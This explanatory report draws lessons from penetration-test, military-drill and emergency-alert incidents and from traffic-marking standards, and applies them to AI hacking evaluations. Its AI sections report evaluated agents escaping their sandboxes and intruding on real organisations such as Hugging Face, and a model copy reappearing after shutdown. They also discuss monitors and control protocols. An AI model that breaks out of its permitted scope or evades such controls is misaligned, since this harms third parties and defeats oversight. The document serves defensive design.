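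The security company Lookout (2018) had no connection with the test, but its software flagged the site less than 30 minutes after it went live. The site then showed only a welcome message. As it turned into a convincing copy over the next hour or two, Lookout's staff searched for contacts at the DNC, NGP VAN and DigitalOcean, the company hosting the page. NGP VAN answered at once and then checked that Lookout's warning was not itself part of a phishing campaign. The companies held a conference call that night, and DigitalOcean took the page down within hours, before it had any victims.

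Containment was therefore fast, but the DNC took about two days to recognise that the phishing page was a test. It notified the FBI, and on Wednesday its chief security officer, Bob Lord, briefed the leaders of the state parties in Chicago. Lord called the attempt "further proof" of constant threats, according to VOA News' *Democrats Thwart Hacking Attempt on DNC Voter Database* (2018). Late that evening the DNC announced that the page had been part of a simulated phishing test. According to SecurityWeek, Lord said that neither the DNC, VoteBuilder nor any of their vendors had authorised it.

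The Michigan Democratic Party had authorised the test. DigiDems, a group that supplied technical staff to campaigns, confirmed that it had run the test to check the security of the state party's campaign, according to Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says 'Hacking Attempt' Was Just a Phishing Test*. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) reports that the test was traced through the hosting account to its holder, a contractor hired by the Michigan party.

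Nobody had notified the DNC or NGP VAN of the test. Lord told Barrow that anyone running a phishing test has to notify the other relevant parties so that it does not alarm them. The Michigan party could agree to a test of its own staff, but the page imitated another company's product and could have collected passwords to a national database. If Lord had known about the test, the DNC could have identified it during Monday night's conference call.

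Without notice, the DNC might not have identified the test even by asking in the right place. Barry Goodman, an influential DNC member from Michigan, told Barrow that he and other prominent Democrats in the state had known nothing about the test. If the DNC had asked one of them on Tuesday whether Michigan Democrats were responsible, it would probably have got a sincere no.

### The courthouse arrests of 2019

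In 2019, Iowa's state courts hired the security company Coalfire to test their computers and buildings. Coalfire sent two employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn. The most detailed account of what followed is their court filing, *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It presents one side of a lawsuit, but it relies heavily on police body-camera footage.

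The test seemed to have almost everything it needed. The rules of engagement covered 8 to 13 September, permitted lock-picking, and listed the Dallas County Courthouse among the buildings. The courts approved secret entry as long as the testers did no significant damage, such as breaking windows, and asked Coalfire not to tell local police in advance. DeMercurio and Wynn carried an authorisation letter signed by three court officials. On the morning of 10 September, a court employee congratulated them on getting into another of the buildings undetected.

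Shortly after midnight on 11 September, the two entered the Dallas County Courthouse, deliberately set off the alarm and waited for the police. At 12:41 a.m. they handed a deputy their driving licences and the letter. A sergeant rang one of the signatories, Andrew Shirley, who confirmed the test. Deconfliction took about 12 minutes. By 12:53 the sergeant had told the other officers that the pair were "good to go", and a minute later a deputy said they could leave.

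Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He objected that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the state, and ordered both men arrested. They were under arrest for burglary by 1:04 a.m.

DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail. A magistrate raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each, and later said that nobody had told her the state courts had hired them. The county attorney reduced the charges from burglary to trespass in October, and all charges had been dropped by January 2020, an outcome that Security Boulevard's *Exculpated the Iowa Confusion* (2020) welcomed. The two men sued the county and Leonard. On 21 January 2026 the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000. Their lawyer, Martin Diaz, announced the agreement in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). The settlement did not decide who had the power to authorise the test,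 and Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard kept calling the testers' actions illegal after the charges were dropped.

The test lacked the county's consent. Diaz called the case a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts. In October 2019, an outside law firm that investigated for the courts similarly concluded that the greatest problem was the failure to consider the effect on the counties, which provide security for their courthouses (Associated Press, 2019). It was unclear whether the state courts' authority extended beyond courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

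The firm also found the contract ambiguous about testing after business hours. The rules allowed physical attacks "during the day and evening", which the testers interpreted in their filing as 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. Mountain Time, although Iowa is on Central Time. Clearer wording would have helped the testers afterwards, but Leonard objected that night because of ownership rather than the hour.

Leonard testified that another reason was that he did not know the people the letter listed to call. He did not accept that they were state employees until a court administrator he trusted confirmed it between 7 and 8 a.m. NGP VAN had the same worry about Lookout's warning. A telephone number supplied by a suspect proves little to someone who cannot check it independently. Even a contact Leonard trusted might not have prevented the arrest, because he did not think the state could authorise a test of that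 building.

Under TIBER-EU, the control team would have included someone from the top of the escalation chain, who in Dallas County was the sheriff, Leonard. The courts could have told him in confidence and still tested how the deputies responded. Instead, after the arrests, Iowa's chief justice, Cady, banned break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. He also required the court administrator to approve future contracts personally, with input from sheriffs and others.

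The records from that night also show the value of an automatic log. The dispatch log has Sheriff Leonard arriving at 1:06 a.m. because he did not tell the dispatcher sooner, but body-camera footage shows him there at 12:56. The arrests happened between those two times, so anyone relying on the dispatch log would wrongly conclude that the sheriff arrived after them.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

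An organisation reached by an escaped AI agent is worse placed than the DNC or the sheriff. The DNC could trace the test to one of its own state parties, and the sheriff's deputies had a letter with names on it. A company broken into by an agent may have no tie to anyone involved in the evaluation. Some of a penetration test's safeguards still work for that company because the operator can provide them alone, but others depend on an agreement the company never made.

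#### Logs, contacts and the power to stop

The activity logs used in penetration testing also suit tests of AI agents. An agent issues commands through software, so the operator can record each one without relying on a tester to write it down. The transcript may still lack details needed for a deconfliction call. If hundreds of runs reach the internet through one shared address, the operator needs network records to tell which run contacted the affected organisation. A transcript may also show the command that started a program but not the connections the program made an hour later. The operator should therefore keep both transcripts and network records, with synchronised clocks and a run number in place of the tester's name.

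Checking whether a test caused an intrusion is harder with AI agents than in a penetration test. A small team of human testers can check a few hours of activity in minutes, whereas Anthropic's July review took about a day and still missed an incident. An operator that receives a call about an intruder may therefore have to answer "unknown" at first.

AI tests can also use named contacts, as penetration tests do, at least between laboratories and their evaluators. If someone affected by AISI's test had recognised Anthropic's model and called Anthropic, the company could have passed the question on using a list of current evaluators and their duty contacts. The caller would still have had to find someone at Anthropic who could use the list.

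The operator can stop a run whenever it likes, as a bank's control team can stop a test. A stop word is less promising, because an agent that reads "stop, this is a real system" on a server may think the message is part of the challenge, whereas a human tester would know that the exercise is over. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of this kind of error. The company's models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and they may have interpreted signs of the real internet to fit that belief. An affected organisation should therefore ask the operator to stop the run.

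A bank's control team can rule out a test if an alert falls outside the agreed weeks, but when a laboratory runs evaluations almost continually, the date of an alert would seldom rule one out. Source addresses help an organisation with no connection to the test only if the operator has made them available beforehand.

TIBER-EU keeps a bank's defenders unaware of the test because it is testing them. An AI evaluation measures the model, so it loses no realism if outside defenders can find out afterwards whose agent they encountered. Laboratories may want to keep unreleased models or test questions confidential, but they can confirm that an agent was theirs without revealing either.

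#### Consent and the target list

The consent given for a penetration test does not carry over to these AI tests, because a laboratory cannot consent on a stranger's behalf. An authorisation letter left by the agent might usefully tell the victim whom to call, but it would not make the intrusion permissible. The Iowa courts at least had offices in the building they allowed testers to enter, and their letter still did not satisfy the sheriff.

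A target list protects outsiders only if the agent follows it or the network enforces it. It can also point to the wrong target. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional company the model was supposed to attack shared a name with a real website. Scarfone and colleagues' advice to list systems by address as well as by name would have reduced that ambiguity. A monitor can also use the list to flag traffic to anything not on it.

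#### Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators

Anthropic has adopted several of these elements. On 31 August 2026 it published practices that it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to. Anthropic also follows them itself. They apply when partners run hacking evaluations with their own test software, sandboxes or agents, and they cover four areas:

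- *Isolation.* By default, the agent gets no internet access and can connect only to the model itself. Evaluators should check this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.
- *Checks beforehand.* The model first tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Evaluators also confirm that the challenge has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it.
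- *Scope.* Every prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Evaluators should phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- *Live monitoring.* A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the exercise.

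In a penetration test, these would be the scope, the forbidden actions and the stopping procedure. They should prevent some escapes and shorten others. At AISI, a monitor given the scope might have ended each run at its first action against a real person.

The practices do not ask evaluators to provide a number that outsiders could call or to notify anyone whose systems an agent has reached. They also set no deadline for telling Anthropic about an escape and no minimum period for keeping logs. The person whom the monitor alerts has instructions about the run but none about the people affected by it. An evaluator could follow every practice and still leave an open-source maintainer not knowing who had sent the malicious code.

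Rules of engagement already contain most of what is missing: a call plan, a decision on who informs outside bodies, and a minimum set of log fields. An operator could adopt all three without knowing in advance whom its agent might reach. Anthropic has said it will keep refining the practices with its partners, so it could still add them.

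## Exercise control and message markings in military and emergency drills

A bank's control team mostly watches and answers questions. In a military or emergency exercise, the control team also runs the scenario, plays the roles of everyone who is not taking part, and decides when to stop. It marks the exercise's messages so that anyone who receives one can tell it is part of a drill. People still mistook a test for a missile attack in 1979 and 2018, and the records of both cases give times to the minute.

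### The white cell

*Cyber Exercise Playbook* (Kick, 2014) explains how to run exercises in which several countries' staff defend computer networks against a mock attack. The manual comes from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. In its design, an exercise control group runs the scenario, while a white team enforces the rules, watches the defenders and makes sure that the exercise does not disrupt their real work. Organisers often put both groups in one room and call them the white cell.

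A controller handbook from ShakeOut, an earthquake-drill programme, describes simulators who play the organisations that are not taking part, usually from a room called the simulation cell. A player who would ring the fire service in a real disaster rings the simulation cell instead, which keeps the drill off real emergency lines. When the Democrats reported the fake login page in 2018, no simulator was standing in for the FBI, so the report went to the FBI itself.

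The script is a master scenario event list. Each entry, called an inject, has a time, a place in the sequence and the reaction the planners expect. For example, at 10:15 a simulator posing as a bank might report that customers cannot log in, and the defenders should check their logs and open an incident. If the red team fails to break in as planned, the control group hands the defenders a card announcing the break-in so they can still practise their response. If the red team finds a weakness nobody expected, the planners can add an event during play.

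The surest way to keep real and exercise information from mixing is to use separate equipment. Kick recommends a cyber range, an isolated network that staff can reset afterwards. MITRE specified separate databases for a US Air Force command computer that handled both real and exercise reports. Telephones and radios are harder to duplicate, so the State of Oregon's *EXPLAN Template Appendix C Communications Plan* requires that exercise traffic never interfere with real emergency traffic.

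Some exercises run on live networks because these are more realistic. Mock and real attacks then look alike, and the white cell, the group that controls the exercise, has to tell them apart. When the defenders report something suspicious, the white cell asks the red team, which must confirm or deny its involvement within 30 minutes, compared with the seven days Hugging Face waited for the same answer.

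### Words and fields that mark a drill

The simplest marking is the word "exercise", spoken several times at the start of a message and again at the end. Repetition helps a listener who joins late or misses part of the call.

Players also need a way to say that something is real. Once everyone expects injuries and fires to be part of the plot, colleagues may take a player with a broken leg for a good actor. Ready Scotland's *Exercise activity*, a guide for emergency planners, lists three code phrases that follow the exercise's name:

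- "Safeguard" suspends play for a time because a player is hurt.
- "No Duff" introduces real information.
- "Terminate" ends the exercise.

Australian trainers use the same phrase. The NSW Government's *Conducting the exercise* requires it before any report of a genuine injury or incident. An American template from the National Academies uses the plainer "real-world emergency", which a newcomer can understand without a briefing.

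Warning software needs a marking that it can read. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* is a standard message format with which one alert can set off sirens, broadcasts and road signs together. Every message must have a status, which takes one of five values:

| Status | How recipients should treat the message |
|---|---|
| Actual | Everyone it targets acts on it |
| Exercise | Only designated exercise participants act on it |
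| System | It supports the alert network's internal functions |
| Test | It is for technical testing, and everyone disregards it |
| Draft | It is a template or draft, and nobody acts on it yet |

People taking part in a drill should act on a message marked "Exercise" as the plan directs, but ignore one marked "Test", which indicates a technical test.

Suppose a county rehearses a dam failure. The main fields of its message might read:

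| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| identifier | dam-drill-012 |
| sender | alerts@county.example |
| sent | 2026-11-10T14:10:00-00:00 |
| status | Exercise |
| msgType | Alert |
| scope | Restricted |
| restriction | Participants in Exercise High Water |
| note | Exercise High Water, event 12 |
| headline | EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE: dam failure, leave the valley |

A receiving system should check the status first. The valley's sirens stay silent because the residents are not participants. A participating fire station shows its crew the message with the word "exercise" still on the screen. The note identifies the drill, in case two are running. If someone set the status to "Actual" by mistake, the sirens could sound despite the headline, unless the software held back contradictory messages for a person to check.

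The format also allows a message sent by mistake to be cancelled. The cancellation names the sender, identifier and time of the message it withdraws. In the scenario OASIS used to design the format, telephone systems then stop dialling, broadcasters air the cancellation, and road signs return to normal.

### The false attack of 9 November 1979

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, was testing computers in 1979 with software that simulated a Soviet attack. On 9 November the simulated missiles appeared on its live warning display, with nothing to mark them as a test. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, forwarded an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter.

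According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and correctly began their alert procedures. Within 60 seconds, officials at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, noticed inconsistencies. The display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but working radars had detected none. In less than six minutes, officials agreed that the warning was false.

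The military had nevertheless begun to react. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Brown was defending a system that his own department ran, and his figure of six minutes is open to dispute. According to the headline of another National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on its screens. According to a famous story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from waking the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019)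 dates it to another false alarm, on 3 June 1980.

Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The remedy did not depend on the cause. Brown wrote that nobody would again connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* reports that NORAD later built a separate site for testing software.

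Officials recognised the test in minutes because they had evidence that did not pass through the faulty display. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that satellites detect the heat of a launch while radars track the missile. Data from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine missiles also went straight to the other command posts. Without that data, the posts would have had no quick way to check NORAD's display.

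The false alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a filler message that NORAD continually sent the other command posts to check that its lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD then removed the missile count, so that the message reported only the state of the lines.

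### The Hawaii alert of 13 January 2018

Hawaii's emergency agency regularly rehearsed its response to a missile attack. In each drill a supervisor, posing as the US military's Pacific Command, telephoned the officers who send public alerts. The officers were then supposed to send a test message that stopped at the gateway of FEMA, the federal emergency agency. On 13 January 2018 one of them instead sent a real alert to the whole state.

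Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, reconstructed the morning for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The night supervisor plays a recorded warning to the day shift by telephone |
| 8:07 | An officer sends a live missile alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert is public |
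| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | Staff telephone FEMA, and all agree within 45 seconds on the type of message to use |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, radio and television |

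The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, it used the script for a real alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert reported in writing that they had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". The FCC could not verify this account because the officer refused an interview. The other officers who heard the call understood that it was a drill.

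Nobody with authority over the drill was in the room to correct the officer. The night supervisor had mentioned the drill only minutes beforehand, and the day supervisor thought it was for the departing night shift. Officers chose live and test messages from the same menu, and the confirmation prompt for both referred only to "this Alert". If the officer believed the attack was real, a status field would not have prevented the mistake, because the officer would have chosen "Actual".

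The agency knew within two minutes that the alert was false, but took another 36 to tell people through the channels that had alarmed them. The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from repeating the alert, but did not send an all-clear or remove the alert from phones that had already received it. The agency had no prepared correction and no procedure for sending one. Even on social media, the first authoritative public announcement took 13 minutes, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. Because the governor had forgotten the password, he did not share the agency's post until 8:24.

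Hawaii has since required two officers to approve every alert and test, told supervisors to expect advance notice of drills, and written a correction template. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told senators that requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert, since only one person had misunderstood. According to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018), the FCC's final report advised agencies to word real alerts clearly differently from tests and to limit which employees can write drill messages.

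### Able Archer 83

A marking helps only those who can see it and have reason to trust it. In November 1983 NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The participants knew it was a drill, but Soviet intelligence was watching from outside, and the Soviet military put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. A secret US review from 1990, released in 2015, concluded that Soviet leaders may genuinely have feared an attack. Nate Jones, who has collected many of the declassified documents, also considers the danger serious. Simon Miles, who has studied records from the Soviet side, argues that Moscow's leaders did not expect an attack and that the story of a near-war is largely a myth.

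A Soviet officer could not have relied on the word "exercise", because a country preparing a surprise attack might well call its preparations an exercise. States partly address this by notifying each other of large exercises in advance.

### The two opposite errors

In 1979 and 2018 people mistook a test for a real attack. The opposite error is to mistake a real event for a test or another false alarm. In the 1980 incidents the command posts quickly recognised the false data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater later asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began while they were still looking for the fault. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 incident that such false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

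A precaution against one error can make the other more likely:

| Precaution | Error it reduces | How it can cause the other |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating "exercise" | A test taken for real | Players dismiss a real report that arrives during the drill |
| Saying "No Duff" or "this is not a drill" | A real event taken for a test | Someone uses the phrase in a drill for realism, and a listener believes it |
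| Setting the status to "Exercise" | A test taken for real | Someone reuses the drill message in a real emergency without changing the status |
| Requiring a second person's approval | A test taken for real | A real warning waits because the second person doubts it or is away |

The wording in Hawaii could have caused both errors. It convinced one officer that day that a drill was real. If the agency had kept using it in drills, officers might have learned to disregard "this is not a drill", even in a real attack.

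How much weight defenders should give a marking depends on how much damage each error would do. If ignoring a real intrusion does 50 times as much damage as interrupting a harmless test, defenders should respond whenever the chance that an alert is real exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. A marking that lowers the chance from 50% to 5% should not change their response. They should stand down only if the marking lowers the chance below about 2%, and a word that any intruder can copy will rarely do that.

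This calculation assumes that a test is harmless. An escaped AI evaluation began as a test but is also a real intrusion, so neither "Exercise" nor "Actual" describes it fully. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to an evaluation and let the run continue. A label for AI tests therefore needs to show separately who is running the agent and whether it is still within its permitted limits.

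### A control cell for an AI evaluation

A large hacking evaluation may involve hundreds of agents working at once, without the white cell's script of expected events. A control cell for such an evaluation could still compare what the agents do with what their tasks require. It would watch for:

- connections to addresses outside the evaluation, including ones that pass through shared services such as a package server
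- passwords or access keys that the operator did not supply
- messages between runs that should be separate
- agents that name real organisations or reason that a target is real
- enquiries from outsiders, and public reports of intrusions by unknown AI agents

The operator's existing security staff could do most of this. Reading other organisations' incident reports is less usual, but it would have mattered on 16 July, when Hugging Face publicly described its intruder. Someone in the cell should be responsible for searching the operator's records to check whether an agent described in such a report could be the operator's own.

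The cell needs evidence independent of the agent, just as the command posts in 1979 needed data independent of NORAD's display. An agent that treats its environment as a simulation will describe a real company as part of the challenge, and a monitor that reads only the agent's reasoning may accept that description. A record of outgoing connections would show contact with a real address regardless of how the agent described it.

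#### Who is awake

An evaluation that runs overnight needs someone on duty with the authority to halt every run without first finding a manager. When agents first took data from Hugging Face's production systems, it was 9:38 on a Friday evening in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness.

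A small evaluator may not be able to afford such a rota. It could run its riskiest evaluations only while staff are present, or have the software pause them when nobody answers an alert. A pause wastes computing time and may spoil a long run, but restarting an evaluation is much cheaper than cleaning up another company's servers.

Staff can rehearse the response with injects. A colleague could ring the duty line posing as a company under attack, give a time and a network address, and measure how long the cell takes to answer. The caller would need to tell the cell's leader beforehand and agree on a phrase, such as "No Duff", to mark a real report in case a company that is actually under attack rings during the drill.

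#### OpenAI's escalation plan

The nearest existing arrangement is the misalignment protocol that OpenAI set out in its incident report, which is partly in operation and partly still under development. Monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false positive before OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both targets are met, a serious escape should lead to a pause within about an hour. On 19 July, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping runs.

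OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to a page, and on tools that halt runs by agent type or task. These would help with a problem from July, when another copy of the model family turned up after the supposed shutdown.

The protocol will link severity levels to particular kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between runs. This could correct the mistake of 27 June. Tracing an alert to ExploitGym would no longer be enough to close it, because agents exchanging messages across runs would itself be a reason to escalate. But if OpenAI's definition of a false positive includes any alert from a known evaluation, the 30-minute rule would let the same run continue.

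OpenAI also plans to settle who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. During an exercise, a white cell would normally hold all these powers. Restart approval matters because agents got back onto the internet soon after OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July. OpenAI's outline includes notifying outsiders "where appropriate", but it has no deadline for doing so and no assigned person to take calls from an organisation that suspects it has met one of OpenAI's agents.

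#### When the cell does not know

A white cell can confirm that an attack was part of the exercise because the red team tells it what the attackers are doing. An AI agent isn't required to report its actions unless the operator builds in that requirement, and even then its report may be wrong. None of OpenAI's agents is known to have warned a human.

A control cell can mislead the organisation that calls it if the cell does not know that an agent has left its sandbox. Suppose Hugging Face had reached an OpenAI control cell on 13 July. The staff on duty would have checked their list of evaluations and found only runs that were supposed to be in sandboxes. If they had then answered "not ours" in good faith, Hugging Face would have gone back to looking for a criminal with more confidence than before. Until the cell has checked its network records, it should answer "unknown" and pause any run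 that could have reached the caller.

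## Marking test traffic so that it can be traced

A test mark names the operator of a test and gives a contact. The operator attaches it to the test traffic or publishes it about the traffic's source. An organisation affected by an unknown agent would then need to ask only that operator whether the agent was part of a test. Researchers who scan the whole internet have marked their traffic for more than a decade, and several AI companies now sign some of their agents' web requests. None of the operators in the 2026 incidents has reported marking the runs that reached outsiders.

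### Marks from weakest to strongest

| Mark | Where the receiver finds it | What it shows | Who can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | In the web request | What software the sender claims to use | Anyone |
| Reverse DNS and a web page | By looking up the source address | Who runs the machine at that address | Anyone, unless the receiver also checks that the name leads back to the address |
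| Published address ranges | In a list on the operator's website | That the operator uses the address | Anyone else who can send from the same address |
| Trace header | In the web request | An identifier that the operator can look up | Anyone who has seen a real one |
| Cryptographic signature | In the web request | That someone with the operator's private key signed it | A thief who has the key, or someone who resends a signed request before it expires |

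Every web request includes headers, short lines of text about the request and its sender. The user-agent header names the sender's software, but the sender can write anything there. In *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) asked OpenAI's browsing agent to visit a page that recorded its headers. The user-agent was that of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, but another header in the same request gave the operating system as Linux. OpenAI's search crawler is easier to recognise because its user-agent includes its name and a link to a page about it.

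An accurate user-agent may identify the program that sent a request but not the person who ran it. On 25 August 2026, an unfamiliar visitor with the user-agent "arwp-scanner/0.1" requested the same seven pages eight times from the site of a blogger who writes as hrbrmstr. *A Scanner Named ARWP* (2026), hrbrmstr's account of the incident, reports that a web search soon led to an open-source project and its author. But the requests came from machines that GitHub lends to its users to run code, so the addresses did not reveal who had started the scan.

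The domain name system (DNS) turns names into numerical addresses, and a reverse lookup turns an address back into a name. Willison used a reverse lookup to check a visitor that identified itself as the crawler of the search company Yandex, and got a name ending in spider.yandex.com. Whoever controls an address can give it any name, so a careful receiver then checks that the name leads back to the same address. Only someone who controls Yandex's domain can make that second lookup succeed.

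An operator can also publish a list of its addresses. This works well if nobody else uses those addresses, but many operators rent machines from cloud companies. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that the cloud company and its customer may both list the same address, which makes it hard to tell which of them sent a request.

A trace header contains an identifier for the run. The header is as easy to copy as a user-agent, but nobody can guess the identifier if it is long and random. If the operator finds a request's identifier in its records, the request came either from that run or from someone who had seen the run's traffic.

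Palo Alto Networks' *Dedicated Trace Header in Outbound AI Red Teaming Requests* describes such a mark in a commercial product that tests customers' AI systems with hostile prompts. Every request the product sends has a header named `x-airs-red-teaming-trace-id`, which contains a random identifier. The customer's security staff can find all the test traffic with one search and match individual requests to their own logs.

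This suits a customer who ordered the test and knows what the header means. A stranger could guess from the name that the request was part of a red-team exercise, but the company describes no contact or signature for confirming this. The company also suggests using the header to filter test requests out of security alerts. If a customer did so without checking the identifiers, an attacker could add the header to avoid triggering alerts.

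### What internet scanners already do

Like an escaped evaluation, an internet-wide scan reaches people who never agreed to it. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) draws on a decade of running a popular scanning tool. It recommends that researchers set up reverse DNS, put contact details in WHOIS (the public register of who holds each block of addresses), and run a website that explains the scan and lets people opt out. It also recommends that they tell their own IT staff, who may get the first complaint, and check how the scan will look in other people's logs, since some harmless connections show up as failed logins.

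#### A common format

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has published a common format for such marks as RFC 9511. It is advice, not a binding standard. Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman, in *Attribution of Internet Probes*, describe two ways for a sender to identify its probes, the packets it sends without being asked:

- *A file at a fixed address.* The receiver does a reverse lookup on the source address and requests the file `/.well-known/probing.txt` from the resulting name. If the address has no name, the receiver requests the file from the address itself. The file gives a contact, an expiry date, preferred languages and a one-line description of the probes.
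- *A link in the packet.* The sender puts the location of the file, an email address or a telephone number at the start of the packet's data, followed by a zero byte to show where it ends.

The file leaves the traffic unchanged and covers every kind of connection from the address, including login attempts that don't involve a web page. It is impractical when many senders share an address or when addresses change often. A link in the packet works in those cases, but it can change how networks treat the packet. Linux, for example, discards packets that carry the link in one of the optional fields RFC 9511 suggests. Senders can use both methods so that the receiver can check one against the other.

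#### How well it works

Many scanners still don't identify themselves. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) examined 1,407 addresses used by four companies that scan the internet for connected devices. Most Shodan and Censys addresses had reverse DNS entries that named the company. The FOFA and ZoomEye addresses had no such entries, and receivers could not tell that the scans came from those companies.

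An operator can be traced even when only some of its machines are marked. *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) investigated an operator that ran public time servers and, from more than 3,000 addresses, scanned the computers that used them. Many of those addresses had no reverse DNS entry, but the researchers identified the operator from the ones that did and emailed it. The operator then added entries for most of its scanning machines.

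Someone also has to read the replies. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) reports that a marked scan of email servers drew 89 messages to its contact address, 52 of them generated automatically by intrusion-detection tools. A laboratory that published one address for all its evaluations would need a way to spot an urgent message from a victim among the rest.

ZMap's history shows why a mark should name the operator. For years the tool put the number 54321 in a field of every packet, which identified ZMap but not the person using it. Criminals also used ZMap, and variants of the Mirai and Medusa botnets adopted it between 2021 and 2023. Some modified versions of ZMap removed the number, and in early 2024 the official version began using random numbers by default.

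### How a signed request works

Anyone can copy a name, but only someone with the operator's private key can produce its signature. The IETF published a general method for signing web requests, HTTP Message Signatures, as RFC 9421 in February 2024. It leaves open where the receiver finds the key. Web Bot Auth is a protocol that settles this for crawlers and AI agents. A request goes through these steps:

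1. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It publishes the public key on its website at a fixed path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
2. For each request, the operator's software chooses which parts to sign. These must include the domain that the request is going to and the header that gives the location of the public key.
3. The software writes those parts out in a fixed format. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the public key and a tag that identifies the protocol. The resulting text is the signature base.
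4. The software signs the signature base with the private key. It then adds three headers to the request: `Signature` holds the signature itself, `Signature-Input` lists what it covers, and `Signature-Agent` gives the location of the key.
5. The receiver fetches the public key and rebuilds the signature base from the request as it arrived.
6. The receiver checks the signature against the public key and makes sure that it has not expired.

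The sender and receiver build the signature base separately because a request can legitimately change in transit. Intermediate servers may reorder headers or add new ones without affecting the result. If someone alters a signed part, the receiver's signature base no longer matches the sender's and the check fails.

#### ChatGPT agent

The request that Willison recorded had a signature covering the domain, the path, the method (whether the request fetches or sends data) and the location of the key for checking the signature. The key was on OpenAI's chatgpt.com domain. OpenAI's software signed the request at 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025, about two seconds before it reached Willison's server, and the signature was valid for one hour. Although the user-agent looked like an ordinary browser's, a site that checked the signature could tell that the visitor was OpenAI's agent.

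The checking software has to follow the format exactly. Engineers at the ticket company SeatGeek, who built their own checker, warn against including the part of the web address after the question mark when the signature covers only the path, and against assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. A genuine request can therefore fail the check because of a mistake in the receiver's software. It can also fail because a server in between has altered it.

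OpenAI has since renamed the product. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the signed requests now come from ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser, though security services such as Akamai still list it as ChatGPT Agent. An investigator who searched only for the new name could miss those listings. OpenAI also tells site owners to make sure that intermediate servers preserve the three headers.

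#### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the parts of the request it covers. As Meunier and Major note, it does not show that the agent is harmless or has permission to be there. If the signature covers only the domain, anyone who captures the request can reuse the signature on the same site, with different content, until it expires. Their draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare, the internet company that proposed the protocol, suggests about a minute.

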